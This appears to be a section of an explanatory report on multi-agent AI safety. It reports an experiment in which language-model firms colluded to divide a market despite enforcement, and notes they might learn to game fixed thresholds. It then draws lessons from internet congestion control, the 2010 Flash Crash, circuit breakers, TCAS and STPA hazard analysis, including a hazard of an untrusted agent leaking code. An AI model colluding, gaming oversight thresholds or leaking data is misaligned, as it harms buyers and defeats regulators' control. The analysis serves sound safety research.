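Enforced rules lowered the average tier for all six pairs. The written ban made little difference overall, but it reduced the average from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

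The comparison does not isolate the effect of penalties. Firms in the institutional condition also received regular feedback and explicit advice to diversify, while those in the constitutional condition saw the same fixed text every round. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would show how much the fines contributed. The threat of a fine also did not prevent most violations. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

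A bigger problem is that the enforcement program penalised specialisation and dominance, and the tier measures the same two things. Neither is the same as harm to buyers. In the market that Lin and colleagues used, the price was $100 minus half the number of units sold, and each firm's costs were $40 per unit for one product and $50 for the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that Lin's firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Applying the tier definitions to that market gives some odd results:

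| Units each firm makes (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (competitive benchmark) | $63 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | $70 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | 4 |

In the second row, both firms hold back output and raise the price. Each earns $1,500 a round, up from about $1,444 at the benchmark, but their tier is 0, meaning no collusion. In the third row, buyers pay less than they would under competition, but the tier is the highest possible. The program's other test, for firms whose output stayed too similar, might have caught the firms in the second row, but their tier would still have been 0.

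The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced rules stopped firms from dividing the market, but weaker evidence that the rules protected buyers. Total profits were 16% lower than in the ungoverned condition, but fines account for some of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

The designers also knew in advance what kind of collusion to look for, and their program had complete data on each firm's output. The firms could not send hidden messages, return under new names or act through a third company. A regulator of real agents would have to find violations that nobody had described beforehand, using records that the agents or their owners might have supplied.

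## What can engineering and financial regulation contribute?

Engineers and regulators have repaired failures in the internet, the stock market and air traffic control that happened while each system's separate parts were working much as intended. Each remedy depended on conditions that may not hold among AI agents with different owners.

### Congestion on the internet

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Jacobson calls this the first of a series of "congestion collapses".

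Computers send data in small packets. A sender that gets no confirmation in time treats the packet as lost and sends it again. A missing confirmation is a good proxy for a lost packet when the network has little traffic. When many senders are active, packets wait in queues, and a sender may resend one that is only late. The extra copies lengthen the queues, so other senders start resending their packets too. This is an interaction-driven proxy failure. It depends on interaction because a lone sender would cause little queueing, and on the proxy because a sender that could tell late packets from lost ones would not send needless copies.

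Van Jacobson and Michael Karels changed the software that senders used. Under one of the new rules, a sender adds a little to its rate in each round until it detects congestion, usually from a lost packet, and then halves its rate. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets a round. They start at 80 and 10, and each adds 1 per round:

| | First sender | Second sender | Total | Difference |
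|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| After 6 additions | 86 | 16 | 102 | 70 |
| After halving | 43 | 8 | 51 | 35 |
| After 25 more additions | 68 | 33 | 101 | 35 |
| After halving | 34 | 16.5 | 50.5 | 17.5 |

When both senders add the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, but each halving also halves the difference, so they gradually approach equal shares. If they each responded to congestion by subtracting the same amount instead, the difference would stay at 70.

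Neither sender needs to know the link's capacity, the other's rate or how many senders there are, which is an advantage over fixed caps. In the threshold model, a cap of 15 was safe for six agents but harmful for seven. Agents that halve their use at a common signal would make room for a new agent.

However, the basic rule finds the limit by exceeding it. That is acceptable when the result is a lost packet, which the sender can replace, but it would be a poor way to find the point at which a fish population collapses. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes a partial solution, a 1994 method called TCP Vegas that treats growing delays as an early sign of congestion, before any packets are lost.

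An early warning could protect agents in the threshold model too. Suppose ten agents each add 1 unit per round, and an operator tells them all to halve whenever the total is above 90. The total cannot pass 100, because the agents add 10 units per round and only do so when the total is 90 or less. With twenty agents, one round could take the total from 90 to 110. As the group grows, the operator therefore needs to send the warning at a lower total or have each agent add less per round.

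The rule also depends on senders following it. If the first sender ignores congestion and keeps sending 80 packets a round, the second's rate will fluctuate between about 10 and 20. An owner can also get round the rule by opening more connections. If ten of its connections share a link equally with a rival's one, the owner gets about 91% of the link's capacity.

The remedy is nevertheless still in use, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. One likely reason is that most computers got the rule with their standard software, and few users had reason to change it. AI agents, however, can write their own software, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

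*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (2015), a summary of Jacobson's paper of the same name, points out that the paper's lessons apply to repeated requests in other systems. The operator of a job queue could use a refusal as the shared signal and ignore agents that ask again too soon. Other harms come with no such signal. For example, a pricing program that overcharges customers gets higher profits and no equivalent of a lost packet to signal that it should stop.

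### The Flash Crash, step by step

Financial regulators have dealt with programs that belong to competing owners, which makes their experience more relevant to AI agents. The official account of the 6 May 2010 crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Then:

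1. At 2:32, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, probably bought the first batch. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price fell by about 3%.
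3. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, rapidly passing them back and forth. Overall they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

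The fund's program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. If investors who want to hold the contract trade 10,000 a minute, the program sells 900. If fast traders pass another 20,000 contracts among themselves in that minute, the program sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to hold any. The proxy failed because of what other programs did, and the program would have slowed down if it had used a direct measure of willing buyers. It sold its first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the fund had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 in a similar earlier sale, using methods that also took account of price and time.

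The size of the sale alone does not explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the rest by about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly.

A second crisis hit individual stocks. Many trading firms had built automatic pauses into their own systems, and the sudden fall in prices triggered them at about the same time. Each pause gave a firm time to check its data and risks, but together the pauses removed many of the market's usual buyers and sellers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices that nobody expected to use, and shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

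Separate safety measures therefore made this part of the crash worse, while a common pause seems to have helped. CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, credited its pause with giving buyers time to return. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing of events in the official account supports its claim.

### Do trading halts calm markets?

The United States already had a market-wide halt in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%. Regulators and exchanges responded first with a five-minute halt for any stock that moved 10% within five minutes, as Moise (2023) explains in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*. They later replaced this with price limits for individual stocks. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes. Trading across the market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 minutes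 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a rule, proposed before the crash, that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and block those that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors. Such checks can stop a faulty program early, but they probably would not have stopped the fund, which could afford its trades and meant to make them.

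The market-wide halt was used on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. It concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market.

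The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders may rush to sell before a halt locks them in, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect and finds that volatility rises sharply as the market approaches the threshold, making a halt more likely. Data on E-Mini trading from 2013 to 2020 fitted the model. But a market that has just fallen by 6% could be volatile for other reasons, so the data are not conclusive evidence of a magnet effect.

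The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect. On all four days the index kept falling after the 7% halt but recovered before reaching 13%, with lows between 8.0% and 12.2% down. Four days are weak evidence, and on three of them the market hit the 7% threshold within six minutes of opening, which left little time for a rush to develop during normal trading. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, provides better evidence against a rush, though it is also an interested party. It looked at trading just before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back.

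China fared worse. It introduced a halt at 5% in January 2016 and quickly abolished it after it was triggered on two of the first four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices' adjustment to news. In Vereckey's article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen recommends wider thresholds for markets that normally move more. Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs that trading has broken down, rather than relying on price alone.

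A fall in price is only a proxy for a breakdown in trading. In 2010, prices fell partly because buyers could not keep up, and a five-second halt gave them time. In March 2020, there was a lot of bad news, and Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working. The justification for a halt was stronger in 2010.

The same problem could arise with AI agents. Suppose an operator will close a shared electricity reserve when it is 80% empty. An agent that expects the closure has a reason to fill its private battery first, and if every agent does this, the reserve will close sooner. The operator could reduce the rush by limiting each agent's hourly draw well before the reserve runs low.

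Halts also need an authority that can stop everyone at once, and even established exchanges find this difficult. In March 2020, stock exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities automatically, but staff at the futures exchange had to halt related contracts by hand after a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could pause every agent in it, but the open internet has no such operator, so agents there could move their business to a site that was still running.

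### When two aircraft must choose opposite directions

Large airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which helps pilots avoid each other without any central authority. TCAS predicts other aircraft's paths from their signals, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. At high altitude, the system alerts the crew about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, then issues an instruction to climb or descend at about 35 seconds.

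If two aircraft on a collision course both climb, they are no safer than before, so their collision-avoidance systems have to agree on opposite directions. The first system to choose sends its choice to the other, which takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. These rules let identical equipment produce different actions, which copies of an AI model often fail to do when they need to spread out.

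On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

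The two TCAS instructions were compatible with each other, but the controller's instruction conflicted with them. The controller could not see what TCAS had advised, because nobody had activated the automatic link that would have sent this information to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported its descent only 13 seconds before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe had noticed the danger earlier and telephoned Zurich eleven times without getting through.

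The rules were also contradictory. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow TCAS even if this meant departing from a controller's clearance. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual checks and obeying controllers as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

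Agents can run into the same problem when a person who does not know about their agreed plan gives one of them a new instruction. Somebody has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, and every agent has to follow the same rule. In aviation, the automatic instruction from TCAS comes first. AI safety researchers usually want human instructions to come first, because an agent's own objective may be wrong. The two positions are compatible, since TCAS has one narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly, and an AI agent's judgement is much harder to check. A sensible rule for agents might give priority to a few simple protocols, such as a lock that stops two agents from editing the same file, and to human instructions in all other cases.

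TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, works because engineers understand the physics of the danger and both crews want to avoid it. The formal driving rules for self-driving cars also deal with a danger whose physics is known. European rules also made equipment like TCAS compulsory on large airliners. Neither crew gains by sending false information, but two agents bargaining over a price might.

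### Looking for unsafe interactions in advance

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has long argued that accidents can result from interactions between parts that each work as specified. A method based on this idea, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for such interactions before an accident. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) traces the method to MIT and notes that its handbook has four steps:

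1. List the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, if it happened at all, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous action, including a controller's false picture of the system.

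The table applies the third step to the job queue that Anthropic's agents overwhelmed. The loss to prevent is wasted capacity:

| Type of unsafe action | Example in the job queue | Possible safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The queue refuses a request without giving a time to try again | Every refusal includes a waiting time |
| Harmful when it happens | An agent sends a second request while the first is still waiting | Each owner can have only one request waiting |
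| Wrong time or order | All the refused agents try again at the same moment | Each agent adds a random delay |
| Lasts too long | A program keeps asking after its agent has finished | Requests expire unless the agent renews them |

All of these examples can occur with a working queue and well-written agents. In the fourth step, analysts ask why an agent would send so many requests. The agent may assume that a request adds no load, which is nearly true unless many agents are sending them. Manheim traced multi-agent failures to incomplete models of this kind, so STPA is a practical way to look for some of them. However, analysts will find only the failures they think to ask about, and STPA does not show how likely each one is.

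Researchers have begun to use the method on AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied it to an agent of unknown trustworthiness that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to a safety-analysis tool that relies on a language model. The hazards found in the second analysis included an unlogged model call, two documents attributed to different versions of the model without any warning, and a report emailed while errors remained unresolved.

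The second of these hazards also matters for groups of agents, because a test of one version provides little evidence about a team that has quietly switched to another. But both papers analyse systems whose parts the analysts can list. The method is also laborious, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* suggests that language models could do some of the repetitive work.

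A company that runs all its own agents can draw the necessary diagram and impose the safety rules. Organisations that share a marketplace can do this only if they disclose enough about their agents. On the open internet, the diagram would change whenever a new agent arrived, and no one could make every owner adopt the rules. Reid and colleagues ask who could act on each risk, and conclude that for some risks no existing organisation can. Their question would be a useful addition to the second step.

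### Would more varied models help?

Developers can also try to prevent agents from all making the same mistake by building them on different models. Take the earlier example of ten agents that each have a 5% chance of error, in a system that can survive three errors at once. Suppose that copies of a model always err together and different models err independently:

| Number of models | Copies of each | Chance that the system fails | Chance that at least one agent errs |
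|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 23% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 40% |

Ten agents are much safer running ten different models than ten copies of one, but splitting them between two models is riskier than using one. With two, an error in either model affects five agents, which is more than the system can survive, so a little variety can make failure more likely.

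As the last column shows, each additional model also makes serious harm more likely when one error, such as leaking a password, is enough to cause it. Each additional model also makes it more likely that one agent will start cheating in a way that others copy. Variety is most useful when a system can outvote or absorb a few bad decisions.

These figures also assume, optimistically, that different models make independent mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models also share weaknesses, partly because developers train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave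 the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Variety can also make cooperation harder, as it did in the ambulance simulation when copies had learned different driving rules. It does not reliably prevent collusion either. It seemed to help in the simulation by Keppo and colleagues but made little difference in the Cournot market.

Separate owners also have little reason to choose different models. Suppose the best available model completes 90% of tasks and the second best 85%. An owner who switches to the second best loses 5 percentage points of performance, while most of the protection against a shared failure goes to everyone else. If all the owners choose the best model, the system becomes uniform without anyone intending it. A single operator could require a mix of models, and a regulator could do so for essential services such as electricity or payments, but no one can require it across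 the open internet.

Developers can get some of the benefit without changing models. Copies that wait a random time before retrying will not all return to a queue at once, and copies that use a tie-breaking rule like the one in TCAS can choose different actions. Neither method helps when all the copies make the same factual error. In that case, a developer needs a source of information whose errors are different, such as a direct measurement, a program that checks the answer by another method, or a person who has not seen the agents' conclusion.
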